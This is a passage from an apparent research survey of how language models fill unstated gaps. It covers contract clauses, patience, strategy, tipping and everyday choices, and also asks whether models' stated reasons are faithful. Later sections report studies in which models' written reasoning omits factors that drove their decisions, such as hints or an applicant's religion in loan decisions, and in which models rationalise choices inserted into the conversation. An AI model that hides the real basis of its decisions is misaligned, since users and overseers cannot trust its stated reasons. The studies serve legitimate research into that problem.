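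Arbel and Hoffman reply that it isn't obvious whether a removed clause or a natural gap is harder to predict. People tend to leave out terms that are obvious, which would make removed clauses harder. But models are trained on many written clauses, and the gaps that reach a court may concern events nobody foresaw, both of which would make gaps harder. Arbel and Hoffman also argue that the parts of a deal affect one another (a party that accepts more risk will usually want a better price), so the written terms should contain evidence about the unwritten ones.

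That argument works best when the parties agreed on something but didn't bother to write it down. It also has some force when they never thought about the problem but would probably have agreed if they had. Arbel and Hoffman accept that it fails when the parties knew they disagreed and left the issue out of the contract to get it signed. Those parties had no shared intention to recover, so a prediction of what most parties would have wanted can't settle the case.

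The participants also had less information than practitioners usually do. A lawyer with a real dispute can ask the client what happened in the negotiations, read the emails and look at earlier deals between the same companies. The lawyers here had only the document, which suits models better. There were only 48 of them, recruited largely through contacts with law school alumni, so they may not be typical, and they came from several kinds of practice. The results therefore don't show that models would do better than a specialist in bottle supply who had the whole file.

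The multiple-choice format may have helped everyone, since recognising a correct answer is easier than writing one. Arbel and Hoffman chose it because marking free answers would require judging which were partly right. They did ask models to reconstruct the hidden clauses in the 145 contracts, and another model, GPT-5.6, marked 61% of the attempts as correct, or 53% when the models had seen only the description of the dispute. These were different contracts, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 88%, but they suggest that models would do noticeably worse without options to choose from.

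Participants knew that a clause was missing and where it had been, and they couldn't answer that the contract left the question open. The study therefore measures how accurate their default assumptions were, not whether a lawyer or a model would have noticed the gap or mentioned the assumption. Noticing the gap may be the harder part in contracts as well. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) planted flaws in more than 7,500 real contracts and found systematic weaknesses in how models reasoned about the flaws.

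### Can a court rely on a model's reading?

The study is partly a reply to critics of an earlier proposal. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) argued that models could help courts interpret contracts and fill gaps in them. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) objected that the results depended on irrelevant details and that nobody could check them, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

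One of their examples is a prenuptial agreement that treated the marriage as ending when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. The OpenAI model in the 2024 paper favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. Grimmelmann and colleagues gave the same question to a later version, and it favoured the first by more than 2 to 1.

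Grimmelmann and colleagues also put the question as a choice between A and B. In their figures, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave A a probability of 91% whichever date it stood for, and Claude 3 Sonnet behaved similarly. Both models are weak by current standards, and some other models of the time did not have this problem. Claude 3 Opus favoured the second filing in both orders. GPT-4 models were also less sensitive to order, but they favoured the second filing much more readily when the spouse who had filed was called Mark and the one paying was called Jennie than when the names were swapped.

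Arbel and Hoffman's new method addresses some of these problems. Hiding a clause gives the question a correct answer, and shuffling the options prevents a preference for A from inflating the score. The newer models agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. But Grimmelmann and colleagues had already warned that models can agree for irrelevant reasons, and the five shared failures show that agreement can be misleading. Grimmelmann and colleagues also argue that each way of questioning a model needs its own validation, so a good score on four-option questions with neutral descriptions doesn't validate the answer a lawyer gets by describing a live dispute in the client's favour.

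Researchers disagree about how much the wording matters for current models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) concludes that recent models are more robust to rewording than researchers had believed, and that some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how tests score answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) is sceptical about using models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms, but it tested no reasoning models and acknowledges that newer ones might be stable.

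Arbel and Hoffman also reanalysed an experiment by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who had given GPT-4.1 about 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions. By their calculation, rewording reversed the verdict at most 3% of the time on two questions, between 2% and 9% on a third, and between 28% and 52% on the other two. They add that individual people's judgements in Choi's study varied about as much as the models' did. The comparison is fair, but someone whose case depends on one of the last two questions could still win or lose because of how the question was worded. All five questions came from heavily contested appeals, where a judge would be most tempted to ask for help.

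Arbel and Hoffman want each side to be able to submit a model's prediction as evidence, but they don't propose that models should decide cases. Each side would disclose the model, version, prompt and settings it used so that the other could run its own test. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that companies could name a model in the contract, just as they choose which country's law applies.

Both companies could then run that model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. This would make their assumptions explicit while they could still correct them. Disputes could still arise, because a company that disliked a prediction might keep quiet to save the deal. A judge would later have to decide whether the silence meant that both sides had accepted the model's answer or that one had hoped the problem would never come up.

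## The values and preferences models supply when none are stated

When someone asks whether to take a small sum now or a larger one later, the right choice depends on how patient that person is. A model that answers without knowing this has assumed some level of patience on the person's behalf. Researchers can estimate that level from the model's choices and compare it with people's, but a difference doesn't show that the model is wrong. Arbel and Hoffman could check predictions of a missing contract clause against the original clause, but there is no original to check against here.

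### How long to wait for money

Psychologists often describe patience with the formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $V$ is what a sum $A$ is worth to someone today if it will arrive in $D$ days. The discount rate $k$ is higher for less patient people.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. Each choice has a value of $k$ at which the two sums are worth the same (about 0.25 in this case). Anyone who waits has a lower $k$ than that and anyone who takes the money has a higher one, so the 27 answers together narrow it down. The last column here applies the formula to $100 that arrives in 180 days:

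| Who answered | $k$ | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $30 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $18 |

The models look far more patient than the people, but neither level of patience is obviously right. In a savings account that pays 4% a year, $98 would grow to $100 in 180 days, so someone with savings shouldn't accept $78 now instead of $100 then, but someone who can't pay this month's rent might reasonably accept much less. The human figures come from an earlier study that compared heroin patients with other people, so the controls may not be typical. The models may also have seen the questionnaire in training.

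For small models, the result depends heavily on the method. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the later payment to find where two Qwen models switched from taking the earlier payment to waiting. Qwen3-4B's switching points implied a median $k$ of 0.018, seven times its questionnaire figure and higher than the human controls'. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today.

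Stronger models seem to have steadier preferences. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025 and found that the newer ones generally made more consistent choices. Rewording its test of patience in 36 ways hardly changed the score. This is good evidence of a stable default assumption, though measuring patience in a different way would be a stricter check than rewording the question.

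A user can replace this default by saying when they need the money. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt gave a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time, and the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose it at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment about half the time, mainly because it tended to pick whichever option came first.

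### How developers weigh later savings

Software developers face similar choices when they decide whether to spend time now on something that might save work later. In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) asked 33 developers at two Greek companies to imagine managing a project that was ahead of schedule. They could spend the next five person-days either on a feature planned for later or on adding a software library that had a 60% chance of saving work over the rest of the project. The developers had to give the smallest saving that would make them choose the library, first for a one-year project and then for projects of up to ten years.

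The library breaks even at 5/0.6, or about 8.3 days. Answers ranged from 1 to 80 days, and most developers wanted larger savings on longer projects. Becker and colleagues turned these answers into a yearly discount rate,

$$r = \frac{\ln(F/P)}{t},$$

where $P$ is the saving someone wanted on the one-year project, $F$ is the saving they wanted on a longer one and $t$ is the difference in years. Someone who wanted 10 days on a one-year project and 20 on a two-year project would have a rate of $\ln 2$, or 69%. The median developer's rate for that step was about 70%.

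Impatience may not explain all of this, because the developers weren't told when the savings would arrive. A library that saves ten days over ten years is less useful than one that saves ten days in a single year, so even a perfectly patient developer could require larger total savings on a longer project. One developer in the study wanted the library to save at least as much time every year as was spent on it. The apparent discounting may therefore partly reflect a default assumption about how savings build up.

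When Becker and colleagues asked what else they would need to know, the developers mentioned the size and seniority of the team, the complexity of the project and whether it was near its beginning or its end. They had still given a number without this information. Several had calculated the expected saving and then added a margin for the risk, so those developers were not relying on gut feeling alone.

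*Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues, 2019), a replication with 129 people in six countries, found the same pattern, with answers of up to 700 days. Participants also reported which of seven areas, such as testing or project management, they had been responsible for. Those with broader experience discounted less. On a scale where 9 means wanting the same saving however long the project lasts, the median was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for those with the broadest. Years of work experience made no detectable difference.

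Fagerholm and colleagues suggest that people who have worked in several roles can imagine distant consequences more easily. This is plausible, since someone who has maintained old software has seen the problems that earlier shortcuts cause. But breadth of experience was the only one of five background factors to show an effect, and its p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests. Differences between countries may also account for some of the result, since participants in the UK had a median of 9, compared with 2.43 in Germany.

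These results don't show that developers are less patient than models, because the models chose between sums of money, the developers estimated uncertain savings in working days, and the two discount rates come from different formulas. For a fair comparison, researchers would give current models the library question and record both the savings they require and any questions about when those savings would arrive.

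### Which strategy suits the firm

A company that asks for strategic advice may leave out its finances, its competitors and what its owners want. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) describes a study in which seven models chose between pairs of strategies for companies in different situations. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok and that the study used 15,000 simulations. If these were spread evenly, there would be about 300 for each model on each pair of strategies.

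The seven pairs were:

- exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths
- centralising or decentralising
- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation (offering something distinctive) or commoditisation (selling a standard product cheaply)
- automation (replacing human work) or augmentation (helping people do it)

The models mostly recommended differentiation, augmentation and a long-term focus, whether the company was a start-up or a conglomerate. Rewording the prompt or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, adds that detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly. The models disagreed noticeably only on whether to explore or exploit. When they didn't have to choose between two options,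 they often recommended both, which avoids the decision the company asked about.

Differentiation may suit most companies, but the recommendation hardly changed when the company did. A firm with three months of cash left has good reason to put the short term first, and a discount supermarket probably shouldn't stop competing on price.

Romasanta and colleagues think the models learned to associate words such as "augmentation" with progress and "commoditisation" with failure. If so, some of the bias comes from the labels. A manager is more likely to write "Should we cut our prices?" than "Should we commoditise?", and the plainer question might get a different answer.

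Other defaults favour whatever already exists. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), researchers tested 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts, including some about whether to proceed with a policy that involved a climate trade-off. The models recommended proceeding 70% of the time if the policy was already in place but only 34% if it was new. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports no clear bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

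A model could learn both this preference and the seemingly opposite taste for fashionable strategies from text in which people praise innovation in general but defend particular existing policies. Favouring an existing policy can also be reasonable, because changing it has costs. If the prompt doesn't give those costs, the model has to assume some, and the 36-point difference doesn't show whether it assumed costs that were too high.

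Some defaults are much easier to override. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash always recommended well-known skincare brands when the products were otherwise identical. A customer rating less than a tenth of a star higher was enough for a rival to end that dominance. The models used brand as a tie-breaker, which is a fairly harmless way to fill a gap. The strategy default is more worrying because it persisted despite information that should have mattered.

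### Filling in what a manager wants

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) measured what happens when somebody fills such gaps before the model decides. They wrote 30 management problems, each with three kinds of missing or unclear information. One was about a company whose AI companion, Kai, was making some users emotionally dependent. The company's constitution prohibited features that cause dependency, but a new investor wanted people to use Kai as much as possible every day. The outcome of an upcoming AI safety summit would affect the launch, and the task didn't define the "broad market adoption" that the product had to achieve.

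Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended limits and warnings to protect users. According to its answer, the constitution "must override" the investor's demand, and the plan fitted the "likely outcomes" of the summit. Nobody had said whose wishes came first, so Gemini was assuming a value when it presented the constitution's priority as a requirement. It also made a factual assumption about the summit's outcomes. A careful reader could find both assumptions.

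A management expert then filled in the missing information, saying that users' long-term health took priority and that the summit would lead to strict limits on addictive design. Gemini recommended the same option again. Its default had matched the expert's preference, but the original information still wasn't enough to settle the decision. An expert who sided with the investor might have needed a different plan, and nobody tested that case.

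Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini's answers to all 30 problems from 1 to 5. Filling all three gaps raised the average score for respecting the constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since a model can follow a constraint more easily once it has been stated. The scores for agreement with the decision and for the quality of its justification also improved.

However, the answers seemed about equally actionable whether or not the gaps remained, so a manager who judges advice by how practical it looks would get little warning that it depends on guesses. The evidence for this is weaker because actionability scores were high throughout, which left little room for a difference. When 16 practising managers rated a sample of the answers, they gave an average score of 4.61 out of 5.

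Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested whether four models could identify the gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 95.6% of the types, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83.3%. These scores are less impressive than they look because random guessing would average 75%. Every problem contained exactly three of four types of gap, and the models had to name three, so a random guess would get all three right a quarter of the time and two of the three otherwise. The models were also given definitions and examples of the four types and told to look for gaps, which doesn't happen in an ordinary request for advice.

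### Tips, flights and fruit

Small everyday requests leave out preferences too. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 people in the United States with six models on 30 such tasks. The models, which completed each task 100 times, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All six differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks. The team collected the main data in August and September 2024, so the results are best read as a record of models from that time.

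| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit for $50 at a farmers' market, not for $45 at a chain store | 76% | Claude 100%, the others at most 5% |
| Pay $15 for a battery, not $12.50, so that the shop doesn't sell one's data | 70% | All six 100% |
| Pay more for the flight with the lowest emissions | 28% | Llama 3.1 and Claude about 50%, the others 0–17% |
| Suggest English as a Spanish speaker's next language | 56% | All six 0% |

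No single value explains these results. Five of the models almost never chose to pay $5 more to support a farmers' market, yet all six always chose to pay $2.50 more for privacy. Like the models, the people weren't spending their own money, and they may have been more generous than they would be in a shop.

For a restaurant bill, the average tip ranged from 9.0% for GPT-3.5 to 18.9% for Gemini, compared with 19.1% for people. Arunasalam and colleagues still count Gemini as significantly different from people because they compared the whole spread of answers, not just the averages. A user would therefore not always notice a significant difference. The models seldom asked what the user wanted, although GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally asked how much to tip or which stocks interested the user.

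Adding context helped only a little, as it did with strategy. Telling the models that the user was in the United States raised tips slightly, but they stayed below 20%. Tips fell slightly when the prompt set the scene in Japan, where leaving any tip can seem rude. Changing the order of the options greatly affected the models' choices, but no order tested made their answers resemble people's.

No one seems to have rerun the 30 tasks on models from late 2026. The nearest newer evidence is an experiment by Cody Collier, which Neely (2026) describes in *When every AI model gives the same advice*. Collier collected almost 128,000 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. When the question was what to study, the answer was computer science 90% of the time. When it was where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named an option recommended an index fund, which spreads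 money across many companies.

When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models mostly gave the same second choice. Specific details about the user's situation did change the advice. This is one person's work, but an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

### When a default is good enough

A model that adds a tip to a bill has to use some percentage. If users had to answer a question about every such choice, they might as well do the sum themselves. Defaults should be sensible, and users should be able to change them. Developers can also set defaults through the instructions they give a model, which a later section covers.

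A sensible default can leave people better off than their own habits would. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors whose wealth management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant shifted investment from individual stocks towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points. Investors who diversify too little have a lower expected return than they could get for the same risk. The assistant reduced that loss by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with less diversified portfolios. This measure assumes that investors want the highest return for a given risk, but some may have other aims, such as the enjoyment of picking stocks or a refusal to own oil companies.

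A default also doesn't need to copy the variety of human answers. If 70% of users would pay extra for privacy, a model that always pays suits 70% of them. A model that chose at random in the same proportions would suit only

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58,$$

or 58%. By the same measure, Claude's default for buying fruit suited 76% of people, while the other five models' default suited only about a quarter. Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the preferences of the particular person using it, by asking at first and then remembering the answers. A fixed default fails the same 30% of users every time.

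Defaults that work for one person can also work badly when millions follow them. If chatbots recommend computer science to nearly every student who asks what to study, more graduates will compete for the same jobs, and the advice could become worse because so many people took it. Index funds don't have this problem, since they remain a reasonable investment for the next person who buys one.

Users can't correct a default they haven't noticed. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs as Oracles* that people increasingly ask models to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who often hadn't realised how much they did this and were unhappy when they saw the results. The sample is too small to show how common that reaction is, but the finding makes it harder to defend models that assume values without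 telling the user.

When a user hasn't stated a preference, it is often enough for the model to say what it assumed. On a $60 meal, the difference between GPT-4o's average tip of 13.1% and people's average of 19.1% is $3.60, which hardly justifies asking the user. With a short note such as "I added 13%," anyone who wanted to leave more would know what to change.

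## The reasons given for a choice, and whether they explain it

A note such as "I added 13%" shows what the model assumed. A reason also appears to show which assumption produced the choice. If a chatbot recommends the load game test because players often return to saved games, Natalie may infer that it would recommend something else for a game that people finish in one sitting. That prediction about the chatbot can be wrong even if the reason is a good one.

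A stated reason is faithful if it names what actually drove the choice, so changing what it names should usually change the choice. A reason can sound convincing, or resemble the reasons people give, without being faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that explained how they had classified a text by editing it so that the classification should change. Prompting the models to first pick out words that looked like evidence made their edits seem more human, but it also made the edits less faithful.

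### What people know about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

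In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target answer (Tide, in this case) from 10% to 20%, on average across eight word pairs. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave a target answer would have done so without memorising the pairs.

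Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by working out what could plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. A description of a messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact of an extract from a novel, but students who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who read the extract without it predicted that it would.

The researchers had looked for situations where people would be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment concerns what caused a decision, not the process of deciding, which people may still be able to observe. The distinction is fair, but a colleague checking a decision needs to know the cause.

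People explain their choices more accurately when they choose by weighing several visible features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The average correlation between the reported weights and those that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants described their method entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

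These results are compatible with the older ones. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause accurately when it is noticeable and plausible. A product's features are usually both, but its place on a table isn't a plausible reason for preferring it. People are also likely to leave out of their reasons a default assumption they never noticed making.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports were included.

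Raters found the reasons for the swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some reasons referred to features that only the swapped face had. Others fitted only the face that the participant had originally chosen, so people had not always lost track of their real reasons. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps.

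The effect also occurs when people judge text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses, then showed them the rejected one as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was a planet.

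These experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for choices they didn't make, which suggests that fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. They don't show that people's reasons for ordinary choices are usually false.

A practitioner who says "gut feeling" may be describing the process more accurately than one who lists reasons. Someone who recognised a familiar situation and responded in the usual way didn't compare options, so a list of advantages would describe a comparison that never happened. In *An ethnographic exploration of influences on prescribing in general practice*, researchers observed that family doctors rarely looked up medicines and relied on personal routines. One doctor said in an interview that "things are definitely habitual". That answer is accurate, but a colleague couldn't learn from it which cue or assumption mattered. By contrast, the nurses who could detect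 infections in newborns could describe their cues once interviewers asked about particular babies.

Models can also explain a choice after it has been made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers selected a model's choice at random and added it to the conversation. The model's later explanations fit whichever choice had been drawn. This could help explain why ChatGPT 3.5 cited diversity for opposite choices in Natalie's problem.

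Wu also told 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants, because their earlier answer and both responses were still in the conversation. When the earlier answer gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost always noticed the error.

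### Asking for a reason can change the choice

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, some of them reworded as losses. In one pair, the options were a guaranteed 3,500 or an 80% chance of 5,000, which is worth 4,000 on average. The models had to answer with only a letter, a letter and a one-sentence explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation.

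Asking for the one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to those that maximise the average payoff. Asking for the mathematical explanation often moved them further away again. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the payoff-maximising choices. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models hardly changed. All 20 models are at least a year older than the strongest models of December 2026.

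Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may only become wordier when asked for mathematics. They didn't test whether it matters if the explanation comes before or after the choice. If a model writes the letter of its choice first, the request for an explanation can have influenced that choice, but the explanation itself can't. The researchers also didn't ask people for every kind of explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether people's choices would change in the same way as the models'.

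Advice that comes closer to the maximum average payoff isn't always better. Someone who has to pay a debt of 3,500 tomorrow should probably take the certain amount. The problem doesn't specify how much risk the person can take, so the model has to assume it, and adding "explain briefly" to the request can change that assumption. Users may not realize that asking for an explanation can change the answer they get.

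### The same choice by a different process

A model and a person may reach the same choice in different ways. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as an indulgence and others as a practical matter. Like people, all the models chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as an indulgence. On average, this framing made them more than twice as likely to choose it.

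According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, this happens because an indulgence makes people care more about quality and less about price. They tested this on ten of the models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, by slightly varying the price and quality of the premium product. The models became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type, close to the 25% expected by chance.

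A model and a person making the same choice therefore doesn't show that they reached it in the same way. The evidence that their processes differ is less direct, because no people answered these particular questions and the predictions about people came from theory and earlier studies.

The same caution applies to Natalie's problem, where ChatGPT 4.0 and Copilot chose the pair most popular with testers. This doesn't show that they would react as testers would if told that nobody ever loads a saved game.

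### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer but still omit something important. Researchers often test this by adding a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

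Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for similar omissions in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application but approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. The model never cited religion in its reasoning, and treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

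Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed when the applicant's religion was changed. The size of the effect and its p-value imply that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Many of these changes were probably due to chance, and in those cases the reasoning would have been right not to cite religion. The overall imbalance is very unlikely to be chance, though, and the reasons given to an individual applicant would rarely have revealed it.

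Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, ran a similar test on newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the older o3. The models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. Tafveez took cases where a model had skipped the inspection, changed one part of the prompt and checked both the new decision and the new rationale. Except where noted, the ranges cover all four models:

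| Change to the prompt | Decisions that changed | Rationales that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection became free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem became more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| The probability of a problem rose to 70% | 9–66% | 92–97% (Sonnet 4.6 only) |
| The prompt described the evidence as a report that might exist, not as scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |

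The rationales were fairly good guides to the effects of cost and severity. They often didn't mention how the prompt described the evidence, even though this changed many decisions. Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned probability, but probability changed only 30% of its decisions. Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so the percentages don't show how often each factor decides a typical case. Changing the description of the evidence also required some rewording of the information about probability and severity.

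Mentioning a factor that doesn't change the decision isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a model can take it into account and find that other factors outweigh it. The payoffs make it possible to check. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one earned nothing. Suppose that every undiscovered problem makes the launch fail. With a probability $p$ of a problem, launching without an inspection is worth $100 - 250p$ on average. Inspecting at a cost of $c$, and cancelling if there is a problem, is worth $100 - 100p - c$. Inspection is therefore better when

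$$p > \frac{c}{150}.$$

At a cost of 60 points, the threshold is 40%, so a rise in probability from 10% to 70% should change the decision. A model could still reasonably skip the inspection if it assumed that the problem was too minor to make the launch fail, because the prompt gave only the probability of finding a problem. A rationale that cites probabilities and payoffs can look complete even if it omits the assumption that connects them.

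A list of reasons can hide an assumption in the same way. A chatbot might recommend supporting a student because she has no scholarship, has failed all her courses and would benefit from early help. All three reasons could be true, but the list leaves out the downside of giving support that isn't needed. A reader who finds the list convincing may not notice the omission.

Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model can probably choose two of Natalie's three tests without written reasoning, so its reasoning there deserves less trust than it would on a hard calculation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that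 reading a model's explanations helped people predict its answers to altered questions.

### Changing the assumed fact

A user can check a reason by changing the fact it relies on and seeing whether the choice changes. Asking the model what would change its answer is not enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes models' suggestions for such changes as unreliable and recommends testing them in a new session, where the original answer can't influence the result.

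Suppose a chatbot recommends support for a student with a 30% risk of dropping out and gives the low cost of support as its reason. A missed dropout costs 1,000, as before. The user could open new sessions and say that unneeded support costs 200 in some and 800 in others, without changing anything else. Giving and withholding support have equal expected costs when unneeded support costs about 429, so a model that compares expected costs should recommend support at 200 and advise against it at 800. If it recommends support in both cases, the low cost of support probably wasn't what led to the recommendation.

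Each version needs several runs, because a model that recommended support half the time regardless of cost would give different answers in half of all pairs of single runs. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in another version helps show whether any addition to the prompt would change the choice. Arbel and Hoffman's reversed contracts were a larger check of this kind, changing the whole document instead of a single fact.

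A stated reason may have influenced a choice even if the choice stays the same when that reason is removed. Natalie has two good reasons to run the load game test: no other test covers loading, and players may load games often. If she tells a chatbot that players rarely load games, it may still recommend the test because no other test covers loading. To find out whether either reason matters, she would also need to try a version where another tester has already checked loading, and one with both changes.

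The check is harder to do with a practitioner, because she will remember her first answer and may want to be consistent with it. Nisbett and Wilson avoided this problem by comparing students who had memorised the word pairs with students who hadn't, which shows what influenced the group but not what influenced any particular student. A user can test the same model repeatedly, starting each version in a new session.

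## How much answers vary between runs, between models and between people

Repeated sessions also show how steady a model's answers are. A simple measure of this is agreement, the chance that two answers match. If a share $p_i$ of answers goes to option $i$, two random answers both land on that option with probability $p_i^2$, so

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Two random testers among the 127 who answered Natalie's problem agree about 47% of the time (0.535² + 0.426² + 0.039²), compared with 33% if all three pairs of tests were equally popular. ChatGPT 4.0, Bard and Copilot each chose the same pair in every run. ChatGPT 3.5 chose one pair four times and another once, so two of its five runs picked at random agree 60% of the time.

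Different chatbots agreed much less. Going by their main choices, ChatGPT 4.0 matches Copilot, and ChatGPT 3.5 matches Bard. Those are two of the six possible pairings, so two different chatbots agree one time in three. (The formula would give 50%, because it allows for drawing the same chatbot twice, which matters when there are only four.)

ChatGPT 4.0 gave the same answer in all five runs, and so did Bard. Treating each model's runs as five separate testers would suggest that testers always agree, but only 3.9% of human testers chose Bard's pair.

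A model that gives the same answer every time can still agree with people fairly often. ChatGPT 4.0 always picks the most popular pair, so it matches a randomly chosen tester 53.5% of the time, more often than another tester does. But its answers don't show that many testers would choose differently.

### One model repeated is not a crowd

Wu, Wang and colleagues (*CogGym*, 2026) gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments that people had already completed. They ran each model ten times and, for four of them, compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread among people. GPT-5.2 produced 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%.

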